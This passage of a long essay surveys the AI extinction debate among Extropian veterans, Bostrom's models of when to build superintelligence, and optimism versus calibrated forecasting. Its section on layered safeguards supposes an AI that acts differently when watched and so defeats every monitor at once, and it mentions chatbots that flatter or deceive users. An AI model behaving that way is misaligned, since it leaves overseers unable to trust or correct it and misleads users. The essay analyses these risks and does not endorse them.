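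Yudkowsky's case rested on AI systems being black boxes, meaning that their makers can see what they do but not how they do it. Developers train a neural network by adjusting billions of numbers, and nobody chooses what each number does. When More asked whether the danger was specific to language models, Yudkowsky replied that any black-box method would cause remarkably similar problems. He said a safer design would have to be "very white box", meaning that its makers understood how all of it worked. He had intended Friendly AI to be a white box, but said he had since seen people handle AI so badly that he was no longer confident they could manage even that.

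He did not think interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside a network, would be enough. He compared it to learning to read an alien's mind while playing a game against it, when the alien is cleverer than its opponent and getting cleverer. Giulio Prisco, who watched the recording, objected in Mindplex that people are black boxes to one another too. That is true, but no single person is powerful enough to kill all the others, and people's long experience of living together lets them guess what strangers will do.

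More found the scenarios in Yudkowsky's book compelling as stories but thought their endings were decided in advance. He asked why AIs with different training and under different pressures would all turn against people, and suggested that some might settle for a good enough result. Yudkowsky replied that "something with a thousand objectives, none of which is friendly to you", would treat people no better than something with one. He gave the example of Bill Gates, who wants many things but will not give you a billion dollars.

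This answers the point about different goals, since the AIs would only have to agree that people did not matter. It answers the point about satisficing less well. A machine that wanted only a hundred paperclips might stop once it had them, but if it wanted to be certain of keeping them, it could always have a reason to add more guards.

More also said that language models were reaching their limits, were running out of good training data and had not done anything truly novel. By the end of 2026 AI had proved several famous open conjectures in mathematics, so the last claim no longer holds. He had a stronger case when he complained that chatbots flatter their users and collect evidence for whatever the user already believes. But this complaint supports Yudkowsky's position more than his own, because it shows that companies are failing to make AI systems honest even while they can still correct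 them without time pressure.

### Layers of safeguards

Sandberg took a position between the other two men. He thought that messy systems with changeable goals were closer to human brains than a tidy maximiser, and that people might make them safe enough with several imperfect safeguards. Engineers call this the Swiss cheese model, because each safeguard has holes but a failure gets through only where the holes line up. Yudkowsky replied that the title of his book was not "it might maybe possibly kill you".

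If each of four safeguards misses one dangerous act in ten, and their failures are independent, one act in 10,000 gets past all four. An AI that tried 7,000 times would then have about an even chance of succeeding at least once, which fits Sandberg's admission that the layers eventually fail. But if the AI could tell when people were watching, the same trick might defeat all four safeguards at once. Sandberg's layers and Krishnan's conditions therefore both give reassuring numbers only if the failures have separate causes.

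Sandberg worried more about people who would use AI to do harm. He said he had nearly made a biological weapon with a language model's help, which presumably means he got most of the way on paper. When he told a biosecurity researcher, the researcher was dismissive at first, then went pale when Sandberg mentioned another paper he had been reading. Yudkowsky quoted "Moore's Law of Mad Science", which holds that the IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months. If this were literally true, the threshold would fall from 160 to 150 in fifteen years, and more than thirteen times as many people would meet it.

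The two men also disagreed about evolution. Sandberg pointed out that natural selection favours only the spread of genes, yet it produced people, who care about many other things. He argued that a machine with a narrow goal might have successors with richer goals than anyone intended. Yudkowsky replied that nature is also "pretty horrifying", and that he did not want to stake everything on a process nobody controls.

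### Enforcing a treaty

Vita-More asked Yudkowsky what he would do about people who built superintelligence despite an agreement. He described a treaty between the United States and China under which nobody builds it. If North Korea broke the treaty, the two powers would destroy its data centres with conventional bombs, because they would be "more scared of AI than they are scared of nuclear weapons". According to Mindplex, he would count this as a success if humanity survived, even if the bombing started a conventional war. His example is a hard case because North Korea has nuclear weapons and might use them in reply.

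More believed that preventing AI everywhere would take a global authoritarian regime, which he regarded as an existential threat in itself. Sandberg was less dismissive of treaties, and said that long, boring official documents strongly influence how states behave. He said that nuclear weapons need control from the top, while antivirus companies and friendly hackers keep computer viruses in check without it, and he placed AI somewhere in between.

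The control needed to enforce a ban depends largely on the hardware. Making nuclear weapons requires enormous enrichment plants, so inspectors can watch for them without searching people's homes. A ban on AI could work much the same way as long as dangerous systems need huge data centres. Sandberg noted that AI is becoming smaller and more efficient, which would push enforcement towards the regime More fears.

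### Bilateral alignment and human enhancement

Vita-More argued against treating alignment as obedience. She said that AIs express preferences, which may be enough to give them moral standing whether or not they are conscious. In her "bilateral alignment", people would give some weight to AIs' preferences. She compared this to business, where someone who takes every last dime from a deal soon has nobody to trade with. Mindplex reports that she told the others "we're not aligned", even though they were all good people who had known one another for decades.

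Her comparison applies to partners who need each other. Other traders can refuse to deal with a trader who takes everything, but a superintelligence that could make whatever it wanted would have no such reason to hold back. Bilateral alignment may still be ethically right, and it could make weaker AIs easier to work with.

Yudkowsky was most hopeful about human enhancement. He was still recognisably a transhumanist on this subject, though he had disagreed with opponents of the AI doom view on nearly everything else. He distrusted merging with AI, but had "some hope" for making people themselves more intelligent, because many people start out friendly and others can tell whether they remain so after the change. Sandberg has long favoured emulating whole brains in software. Yudkowsky imagined a hundred "extremely paranoid" emulated people who would alter one of their number, watch what happened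 and proceed carefully from there.

Near the end, Yudkowsky said the panel had "factual predictive differences here, not value differences". This is mostly right, since none of the four wanted people to die out. But More had written in 2000 that he found mere survival inadequate, so he might accept a somewhat higher risk than Yudkowsky even if they agreed on the odds.

The Human+ AI Project, which Vita-More runs, was less conciliatory. On its page about the event, the project calls the paperclip maximiser and the black box weak metaphors that ignore feedback and oversight, and accuses Yudkowsky of treating a possibility as inevitable. Goertzel had made the same accusation in 2010. The project planned another discussion with Goertzel, Voss and More, partly about methods in which an AI learns what people want by working with them.

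### Veterans on other sides

Mark S. Miller, a computer scientist at the Foresight Institute, has argued against a ban on grounds many Extropians would recognise. According to the Lifeboat Foundation's summary of his four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, he maintained that a pause would make it more likely for one superintelligence to dominate the world, which he sees as the greatest danger. Presumably a ban would hold back law-abiding competitors and leave anyone who broke the ban with fewer rivals. Yudkowsky cares less about how many superintelligences there are, because he expects people to die either way.

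Bostrom's emphasis has moved in More's direction. *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a commentary on an interview he gave, reports that he thought it would be tragic if AGI were never built, and that he saw a small but real chance of this. He regretted focusing only on the risks, and noted that AGI could help prevent biological and nanotechnological disasters, as he had already argued in 2002. The commentary found only the regret unusual among people who worry about extinction. Bostrom had also begun to worry that AGI might never be built, though he had not concluded that AI was safe.

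Wei Dai, by contrast, distinguished on LessWrong in 2025 between safety problems that company leaders and politicians can easily understand and those they are likely to overlook. He argued that solving the obvious problems may even do harm, because leaders will then feel free to release an AI while the subtler ones remain. Dai most fears mistakes that nobody in charge will recognise in time, whereas More trusts companies to correct mistakes once customers and courts can see them.

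## Deaths from delay against deaths from AI

About 60 million people die each year, most of them from diseases that come with age. The Extropians regarded this as a catastrophe that technology could end, and More and Yudkowsky still do. More argued against Yudkowsky in January 2026 that if AI could cure ageing, each year of delay would let tens of millions of people die. The same belief gives Yudkowsky an argument for caution, since rushing to build AI that could kill everyone would risk the lives of all 8.2 billion people now alive and of everyone who might come after them. Bostrom weighed these losses in 2003 and favoured safety. When he weighed them again in 2026, he mostly favoured speed, largely because he had changed whose lives he counted.

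### Astronomical Waste

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) began with the energy that stars are losing while nobody uses it. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people who live for a century, humanity loses more than ten trillion possible lives for every second it delays settling them. If computers can run minds, the loss is about 10²⁹ lives a second.

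Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though the losses from delay seem to be an overwhelming reason for haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years. A delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is as bad as a 1% chance of losing all of it. Bostrom therefore reckoned that cutting existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of over ten million years. At that rate, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point.

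Later writers have mostly kept the second half of the argument. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom coined the phrase for the loss from expanding into space late, but people who use it typically mean the loss if humanity never expands there.

The conclusion depends on counting people who do not exist yet and may never exist. On a "person-affecting" view, extinction is bad because it harms actual people, and the absence of future generations harms nobody. Bostrom reasoned that if nobody now alive will live to see the settlement of space, sudden extinction would take about 40 years from each person. That would be terrible, but similar in scale to world poverty and disease, so preventing it need not come before everything else. However, he thought it overconfident to put the chance of a life-extension breakthrough within our lifetimes below about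 1%, and people who lived to benefit from one might gain billions of years. Someone who counts only existing people must therefore weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe, and has a strong reason to want speed.

### The paper of 2026

Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's new working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), as a "striking evolution" from *Superintelligence*. The paper mostly develops the 2003 argument about existing people, though its emphasis is new. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Bostrom objects to the more common comparison with Russian roulette because it implies that not building superintelligence is safe, when 170,000 people die every day.

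In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, their risk of dying stays at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, so they live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below 97%. The result depends heavily on superintelligence curing ageing. If superintelligence raised the average only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would fall to 33%.

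Bostrom does not recommend accepting a 97% risk, since people could also wait while researchers make AI safer. He uses his next model to calculate how long they should wait. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth of its value each year. The best wait is then eight months, by which time the risk is 18.6%. Another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points. But in this model 2.5% of people die each year, and about four-fifths of them would have survived the launch, so the deaths during that extra year would offset the gain in safety. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is a little over nine years, and if it starts at 5%, there is no reason to wait.

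More elaborate versions change these numbers but not the pattern. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, and expecting a better life after superintelligence shortens it. When Bostrom combines both with the assumption that extra years matter less to people who already have many, the wait grows from eight months to about thirteen, and the risk at launch is still 18%.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. He expects safety researchers to learn fastest just after AGI exists, when they can study the actual system, so he would move quickly until then and pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely. Amodei's proposed waiting period is a shorter pause at a similar point. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, a ban that exempts national security work might move AI research into the military. He says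 the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### The break-even point for one year

Suppose that superintelligence will either kill everyone or immediately end all death, that a year's delay would only make it safer, apart from the deaths that year, and that every death is equally bad. Counting only people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, because the 60 million people who die in a year are 0.73% of the world's 8.2 billion. Lowering the risk from 10% to 9% would save 82 million lives on average, more than the 60 million lost during the delay, but lowering it to 9.5% would save only 41 million.

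If superintelligence could prevent only half of ordinary deaths, the threshold would be about 0.37 points. Greater danger also lowers the threshold, because many of the people who die during the delay would have died in the launch anyway. At a risk of 50% it is again about 0.37 points, and at the 95% that Torres attributes to Yudkowsky it is under 0.04.

The threshold varies even more between individuals. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country should want a year's delay if it lowers the risk by 0.07 percentage points, whereas an 80-year-old, with roughly a 5% chance of dying that year, would need a reduction of about five points. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have the most to gain from speed. A LessWrong post of February 2026, *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, points out that Western politics is somewhat gerontocratic, so decision-makers may be unusually keen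 to hurry.

By the same arithmetic, Bostrom's model greatly overstates how many people would die during a short delay. He turned 40 years of remaining life into a constant death rate of one in 40, or 2.5% a year. That is more than three times the real rate, because most people now alive will die decades from now. The table shows the effect when the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year. The last two rows apply to someone who cares only about whether humanity survives, for the sake of future people, and who therefore delays AI until the other dangers outweigh the benefit of waiting longer.

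| What counts | Danger while waiting | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 2.5% die each year, as Bostrom assumes | 8 months | 19% |
| People now alive | 0.73% die each year | Nearly 12 years | 6% |
| Humanity's survival | 1% chance of extinction from other causes each year | 8 years | 9% |
| Humanity's survival | 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes each year | 29 years | 1% |

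The wait in the second row should be slightly shorter, because the people now alive will grow older and die at a higher rate. Even so, correcting the death rate lengthens the wait more than most of Bostrom's refinements do. If the risk starts at 5%, however, the best choice in the model is still to launch immediately.

The last two rows also show that caring about future people does not always mean favouring a very long delay. If engineered diseases or nuclear war are likely to destroy humanity first, superintelligence may be worth some risk to protect against them. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole. Binder also worried that selfish people would accept a larger risk, so better safety techniques could sometimes increase the danger by persuading them to go ahead.

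### Replies to Bostrom

Many readers objected to the choice of whom to count. In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit pointed out that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives, and also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Oliver Habryka argued that earlier generations who followed Bostrom's reasoning would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view all things considered, and was examining one part of a more complicated morality.

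Another commenter calculated how long people would wait if they were willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In Bostrom's own model, with a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would be 1,008 years instead of 1,120, and the risk of extinction at launch would fall from 19% to 6%. This assumption seems closer to what most people want, and it makes the case for hurrying look fragile.

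In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complained that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks nobody should launch superintelligence without the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery comparison is weakest on this point, because a patient who accepts a dangerous operation risks only their own life. The Extropian right to experiment was likewise limited to risks people took with their own lives.

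The pseudonymous cousin_it objected that Bostrom's model compares long life with death but omits the possibility that AI leaves large numbers of people in permanent servitude to whoever controls it. Even a small chance of that could outweigh many extra years of life.

### Cryonics and other ways to wait

Some deaths during a delay might be reversible. Cryonics preserves people at very low temperatures after legal death, in the hope that later technology can revive them. It has long attracted Extropians. Alcor, the cryonics organisation that More then ran, preserved Hal Finney when he died in 2014.

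A reader called quetzal_rainbow observed that Bostrom's argument for risky surgery works at least as well for cryonics, which endangers nobody else. Bostrom replied that existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but that hardly anyone uses them.

If cryonics organisations preserved everyone who died, and a friendly superintelligence could revive half of them, a year's delay would result in half as many lost lives and the threshold would fall to about 0.37 points. Preserved people would also have a stake in AI being safe, since nobody would be left to look after them if it killed everyone else. Someone like More, who takes cryonics seriously, therefore has a reason to be patient and less to fear from delay than most people. But as long as so few people sign up, cryonics hardly changes the calculation for the world.

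Better medicine would help more. Bostrom imagines a treatment that, within five years, cuts the rate of age-related decline by 90%. Most people could then expect to be alive in 50 years, so they could wait that long for safer AI. One critic complained that he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is without superintelligence, though he admits it could greatly change the answer. The omission favours speed, because the more likely ordinary research is to defeat ageing, the fewer lives depend on launching early. Wood's appeal for research on ageing rests on the same reasoning.

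### Where the camps disagree about values

Whether to delay AI depends on values mainly when the risk is small. Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and a year's delay would reduce it to 0.9%. The delay would save 8.2 million existing people on average, but up to 60 million people whom AI could have saved would die during that year, so someone who counts only existing people should go ahead. Someone who accepts the argument of *Astronomical Waste* should wait, because reducing the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth a delay of about a million years.

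If the risk is large and time would reduce it, both views favour delay. Halving a 50% risk saves about two billion existing people on average, as many as die in 34 years at the current rate. Anyone who hates death from ageing as much as More does should accept a delay of several years to achieve that. More rejects Yudkowsky's proposed ban partly because he thinks the risk is much lower and that a pause would do little to reduce it. These disagreements are factual, as is the one over whether AI would cure ageing soon.

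More and Yudkowsky also differ about values, but less than the argument over a ban suggests. More thinks mere survival is not enough, and so do Yudkowsky's colleagues. As *Bostrom Goes Unheard* records, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders would consider it "the worst catastrophe in history" if humanity never built AGI. He thought people were far more likely to be too reckless than too cautious. More fears that the controls needed for a ban would be permanent and tyrannical, so here too they disagree mostly about what would happen.

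Yudkowsky's values differ more from Verdon's than from More's. Both of Bostrom's calculations treat human extinction as a loss, but Verdon cares less about whether intelligence remains human. If the machines that replaced people would carry on everything he values, a high chance of human extinction would be a weaker reason for him to wait. Yudkowsky could persuade More by showing that the danger is real and that time would reduce it, but he would also have to persuade Verdon that the machines would not be worthy successors.

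## Optimism as an attitude and as a forecast

More and Yudkowsky disagree mainly about how likely AI is to kill everyone, so it matters how each arrives at an estimate. More taught for years that people should choose optimism because optimists achieve more. The rationalist community, which grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong, teaches that a belief should be as strong as the evidence for it, whether or not the result is encouraging. A person can usually follow both rules, but they conflict when people use the same estimate to stay motivated and to decide how careful to be.

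### More's essay on dynamic optimism

In 1996 a member of the Extropian list asked, "Just what the hell is Dynamic Optimism?" More told him to read the essay first, which More had published in 1990 and was then rewriting for a wider readership. In *PHIL/PSYCH*, More (1997) told the list that the new version was "not so drily philosophical". Members took the essay seriously as practical help. When a woman wrote in September 1997 that she was falling behind and might not live five years, another member replied by posting the whole essay.

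The essay opens at a student meeting in Oxford in the 1980s, where More listened to a proposal for yet another protest over companies that invested in South Africa. He decided that the protesters cared mainly about being against something. He wanted an attitude that would motivate people without assuring them that everything would work out by itself.

Max More listed twelve characteristics of a dynamic optimist, five about interpreting experience and seven about influencing what happens. The most distinctive is selective focus. Nobody can attend to everything, so optimists dwell on whatever encourages them or helps them act. For example, an optimist with a sore back gets it treated but still enjoys a film in the meantime.

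More also gave advice on interpreting setbacks. A woman who does badly at her first job interview can conclude either that nobody will ever employ her or that she should practise her answers. If she draws the first conclusion, she stops applying, gets no job and appears to have been right. More believed that optimism could also be self-fulfilling, because people who expect to make progress try harder, and their progress gives them further reason for optimism.

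More thought a dynamic optimist should believe things in proportion to the evidence, not because they feel good. Dynamic optimists look at obstacles and deal with them without brooding, while dogmatic optimists refuse to look at them. He thought certainty was harmful because people who are sure of success see no need to work for it. When he renamed the principle in 1998, he decided against "active" because it did not imply rationality.

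So More accepted the rationalists' rule, but some of his advice works against it. He wrote that optimists often take success as a sign of more to come, but treat failure as something to learn from. If a method has succeeded ten times and failed ten times, a researcher who counts every success but sets aside half the failures as one-off events will put the success rate at 67% instead of 50%, without denying any of the results. Although More wanted optimists to seek criticism, he saw little use in testing ideas on groups fundamentally opposed to the optimists' goals. Such groups may well be unfair, but they also have the strongest motive to find mistakes.

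### What the studies of optimism measured

More's evidence came mostly from the psychologist Martin Seligman, who used a questionnaire to measure "explanatory style", or how people explain good and bad events. Pessimists blame themselves for a bad event, expect the cause to last and think it will spoil everything else they do. The insurance company Met Life hired 1,000 salespeople from 15,000 applicants, half of them optimists by this measure and half pessimists. The optimists sold 8% more in the first year and 31% more in the second. Met Life also hired 129 optimists who had failed its usual aptitude test. They outsold the pessimists in the regular group by 21% in the first year and 57% in the second.

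These differences are large, but the company did not make anyone optimistic, so the optimists may have sold more because they were also more energetic or sociable. Met Life hired no pessimists who had failed the aptitude test, so the success of the 129 could simply mean that the test was poor. Selling insurance also rewards persistence unusually well, because most calls fail and a failed call does little harm. More's medical evidence has held up less well. He cited a British study of 69 women with breast cancer, in which those who fought the disease optimistically were more likely to survive, but larger studies have since mostly failed to find such an effect.

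The questionnaire also measured how people explain events, not how they estimate probabilities. A salesperson can know that 19 calls in 20 fail and still blame each refusal on bad timing. The findings are therefore compatible with accurate forecasting, and do not show that overestimating one's chances helps.

They also fit awkwardly with personal responsibility, another of More's twelve characteristics. Seligman's team classed the basketball players' explanation "We botched things up ourselves" as pessimistic. That explanation may well discourage a team, but we would hope to hear it from engineers after an accident.

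### When optimism and calibration conflict

Rationalists call forecasters calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Whether optimism is compatible with calibration depends on what the estimate is for.

Suppose an inventor is working on a new battery. If she is certain she will fail, she makes little effort and has a 20% chance of success. Each extra ten points of confidence makes her work harder and adds four points to that chance, so with 90% confidence she has a 56% chance. Her only accurate belief is 33%, because 33% confidence produces a 33% chance. The overconfident inventor is badly calibrated but succeeds far more often than the calibrated one. If she loses only some of her own time when she fails, her overconfidence seems to do little harm.

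Now suppose she succeeds, and a company must decide whether to test the battery for fire risk. Her confidence helped her finish the battery, but it doesn't make the design any safer. There is a 10% chance that the design is dangerous, in which case fires will cost $100 million. A test costs $2 million and catches nine dangerous designs in ten. The expected loss is $10 million without the test and $3 million with it. But if the inventor's enthusiasm leads the company to believe the chance of danger is only 1%, the test appears to raise the expected loss from $1 million to $2.1 million, and the company skips it. That mistake costs $7 million on average.

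The same people often make both kinds of decision. The head of an AI company has to convince the staff that they can solve a hard problem, then judge whether their solution is good enough to release. A manager who has spent a year telling the staff they will succeed is in a poor position to notice that the solution falls short.

The conflict disappears for anyone who can work hard without expecting to succeed. If the inventor worked as hard as she would at 90% confidence, she could honestly put her chances at 56%. The Extropian Lee Daniel Crocker thought he could do this. Commenting on More's ideas, he wrote that he had bet his life and $120,000 on something he lacked the evidence to know, presumably cryonics. "It didn't take belief, just commitment," he said. More also advised people to avoid complaining, but Crocker called complaining "a noble profession if done well". He had a point, since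 complaints are one of the main ways organisations hear about dangers.

People who find this difficult can divide the work, so that one person motivates the team and another estimates the risk. That seems more reliable than More's main suggestion, which was to ask enthusiasts to examine their own enthusiasm. He admitted that there was no sharp line between the optimism he recommended and the passive kind.

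### Professed beliefs and probabilities of doom

In a video interview after Forbes identified him, Verdon said that people need "fuck you optimism", which was Prisco's favourite line. As encouragement for engineers who felt despised, it is motivation in More's sense and probably does little harm. But e/acc supporters are also arguing about whether AI needs oversight, and their choice to be optimistic isn't evidence on that question.

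Andreessen's manifesto uses "We believe" for both attitudes and forecasts, which makes them easy to confuse. His belief in ambition is a commitment, which nobody could refute, but his claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" is a forecast. It needs evidence, and it leaves out any lives that slower development might save.

People worried about AI often ask one another for their "p(doom)", the probability that AI will end in disaster, and this has a similar effect. The number looks like a forecast, but *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that many experts give no date, and that "doom" can mean extinction, a permanent loss of human control or some other catastrophe. The same paper puts Hinton's figure at 10% to 20%, while *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts it at about 50%. When a number is this loose, people can easily end up using it to show which side they are on.

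A person's estimate of the risk also does not determine their attitude. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Amodei's estimate as 10% to 25%, and he runs a company that builds some of the most capable AI in the world.

### Whether pessimism fulfils itself

Optimists can reply that pessimists select evidence too. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone may remember every case of a chatbot deceiving its users and dismiss years of useful service by saying the systems were too weak to do serious harm.

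There is some evidence that each side lacks knowledge the other has. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they may be unable to control. The least worried experts knew least about the ideas behind AI safety. Of all those surveyed, 63% had at most heard the name of instrumental convergence, the usual term for Omohundro's point about machines seeking resources. The most worried knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship. The survey also cannot show whether learning these arguments makes people worry or worried people seek them out.

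The charge that pessimism fulfils itself is more serious. Like More's job applicant, researchers who think disaster is nearly certain may stop looking for ways to prevent it. Fear can also make people reckless, as it did when Yudkowsky hurried to build a superintelligence before nanotechnology arrived. Pessimism could even fulfil itself directly, because language models may learn to imitate AI that turns on people if much of the text about AI they are trained on describes it.

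The safety side's best answer comes from Nielsen, a scientist who stopped working on AI partly because of such worries. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) argues that a strong enough case for an existential risk will probably change what people do, and so avert it. The job applicant's prediction comes true because she gives up, whereas a smoke alarm helps prevent harm because people act on it. Yudkowsky is among the most pessimistic people about AI, yet he campaigns for a treaty rather than giving up.

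Excessive fear also breaks the rule of calibration. If the battery had only a 1% chance of being dangerous and the company believed it was 10%, it would pay for an unnecessary test and lose $1.1 million on average. That is much less than the $7 million lost through optimism, but only because the test is cheap. A ban on AI lasting decades would do far more harm than an unnecessary test if AI turned out to be safe and could have cured ageing.

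### How far the estimates differ

The researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of doom at 99.9%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, puts it at about zero. Larger groups also disagree widely. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 specialists and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. The table compares their estimates with others. The figure for AI researchers comes from *The AI Risk Spectrum*, and the one for Metaculus, a public forecasting site, comes from *The Economics of p(doom)*.

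| Who made the estimate | What they were estimating | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament forecasters, 2022, leaving out the top and bottom 5% and seven who answered zero | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | From about one in a million to 37% |
| AI researchers, 2023, on average | Human extinction within 100 years | 14.4% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026, on average | Extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | 5% |
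| Median AI expert, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills over a tenth of humanity within five years, at some time before 2100 | 2% |
| Median AI expert, 2026, if progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), where "rapid" means that by 2030 AI can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed, much as Hanson and Yudkowsky do, about whether smaller disasters would frighten governments into acting before a huge one.

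The median expert gave a 62% chance of a smaller disaster, one that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70% and the median member of the public 35%. In a survey a month earlier, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters thought AI would be good for the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 42% of the public. The groups that expected more harm also expected more benefit, which suggests that hope and a sober estimate of danger can go together.

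### Whether either side has a record

Some forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be scored. A common method squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a 50% forecast always scores 0.25, and complete confidence in the wrong answer scores 1. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, which scores 0.95, and the specialists had given it 8.6%, which scores 0.84.

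The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* found that both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests. They overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Over the 38 questions settled so far, accuracy had almost no correlation with beliefs about existential risk, so neither the worried nor the unworried can claim that better forecasters agree with them.

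A more worried group forecast AI progress fairly well over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers 421 people, three-quarters of whom saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would have extremely bad results. Their median forecast for the top score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did worse on the effects of AI. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also thought 2% of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the real figure. Predicting whether AI will kill anyone requires predicting its effects as well as its capabilities.

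The old Extropian predictions have proved inaccurate. In 1995 seven people in or near the movement, including Drexler and the computer scientist Nick Szabo, gave dates for technologies such as indefinite lifespans. A later review ranked Drexler last. He had expected molecular assemblers, uploaded minds and the revival of cryonics patients by 2026, and none of this has happened. One defender argued that if all three arrive within the next thirty years, Drexler will have been wrong only by a factor of two. A critic was confident that no more than one of them would arrive in that time. Drexler had done better in 1986, when he predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade.

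Kurzweil's record depends on who grades it. He scored his own predictions for 2009 at 86%, whereas Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave him 7% and complained of optimistic "rounding up" of facts. They may not have graded the same predictions, but so large a gap suggests that many were vague enough to argue about. Max More was more careful, which was good calibration but leaves less to grade. In a message quoted in Hanson's *The Problem with Futurism* (1998), he said he had refused to tell a reporter when a breakthrough in life extension would come, because nobody could time the discoveries it depended on.

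Yudkowsky's forecasting record is mixed. He gave even odds on nanotechnology by 2010, which earns a Brier score of 0.25, the same as a coin toss. He also expected AI to matter enormously when few people did, and has argued that events since 2008 have favoured his views over Hanson's. The sceptics of 1998 were right about Vinge's deadline, but More was wrong in January 2026 about what language models could discover.

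None of this settles how likely AI is to kill everyone, and even humanity's survival until 2100 would only partly settle it. Someone who puts the risk at 1% gives survival a 99% chance, and someone who puts it at 20% gives it 80%, so survival would favour the first forecast by only about 1.2 to 1. It would favour the 1% forecast over a 95% forecast by about 20 to 1, which would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view if people had by then built a superintelligence with present methods. If a treaty had stopped them, his forecast would remain untested, but his critics could still say he had been too gloomy.

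## Who inherits transhumanism

More and Prisco met through the Extropian mailing list in the late 1990s, but they now prefer different names for their beliefs. After a conversation with More, Prisco wrote that he was moving from the label "transhumanist" towards "Extropian", while More was writing an essay series called "True Transhumanism". Verdon calls himself a post-humanist, and some people who fear AI say they are accelerationists about everything else. Nearly all of them want longer lives, greater intelligence and settlements in space. They disagree about whether people now alive should become posthuman or be succeeded by machines, and about who may stop others from trying.

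### Prisco's sympathy for e/acc

In December 2023 Prisco wrote in Turing Church that he had looked for reasons not to call himself an effective accelerationist, or e/acc, and had "found none so far". He liked the movement's libertarianism, although he was more moderate in practice, and he agreed with its founders that minds would eventually have to leave biology behind to spread through the universe. But he also wanted human beings to start settling the solar system this century. Since his favourite state of mind was calm contemplation of the future, he wondered whether he might be a "slow/acc".

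People who fear AI can still belong to the Extropian tradition. A person can share e/acc's optimism about most technologies while thinking that AI might kill everyone. Sandberg, another veteran of the list, takes that danger seriously.

E/acc's founders have not claimed to be heirs to transhumanism, because they consider it too attached to biology. But Verdon seems to object to the label more than to the programme. According to Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, he has said he is "bullish" about finding money to combine people with machines, and called this the "transhumanist path forward".

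### Accelerationists about everything except AGI

In the same article, Torres reports how some people in AI safety describe themselves. When someone asked on Twitter whether there was a version of e/acc for everything except nuclear weapons, bioweapons, AI-enabled warfare and authoritarian surveillance, Bensinger replied that "the term for that kind of e/acc is 'doomer'". Emmett Shear, who ran OpenAI for a few days in November 2023, said he was "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI. The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote a book on existential risk, thinks keeping humanity as it is forever might "squander our legacy".

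People can easily profess such hopes while opposing the technology that might fulfil them soonest. Yudkowsky's hopes are more credible because he has written about a posthuman future for decades and still favours making people more intelligent. He also has something to lose, since a long ban on superintelligence could keep him from living forever. Torres recalled in an interview with Sirius (2023), *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, that Yudkowsky had said he grew up believing he would.

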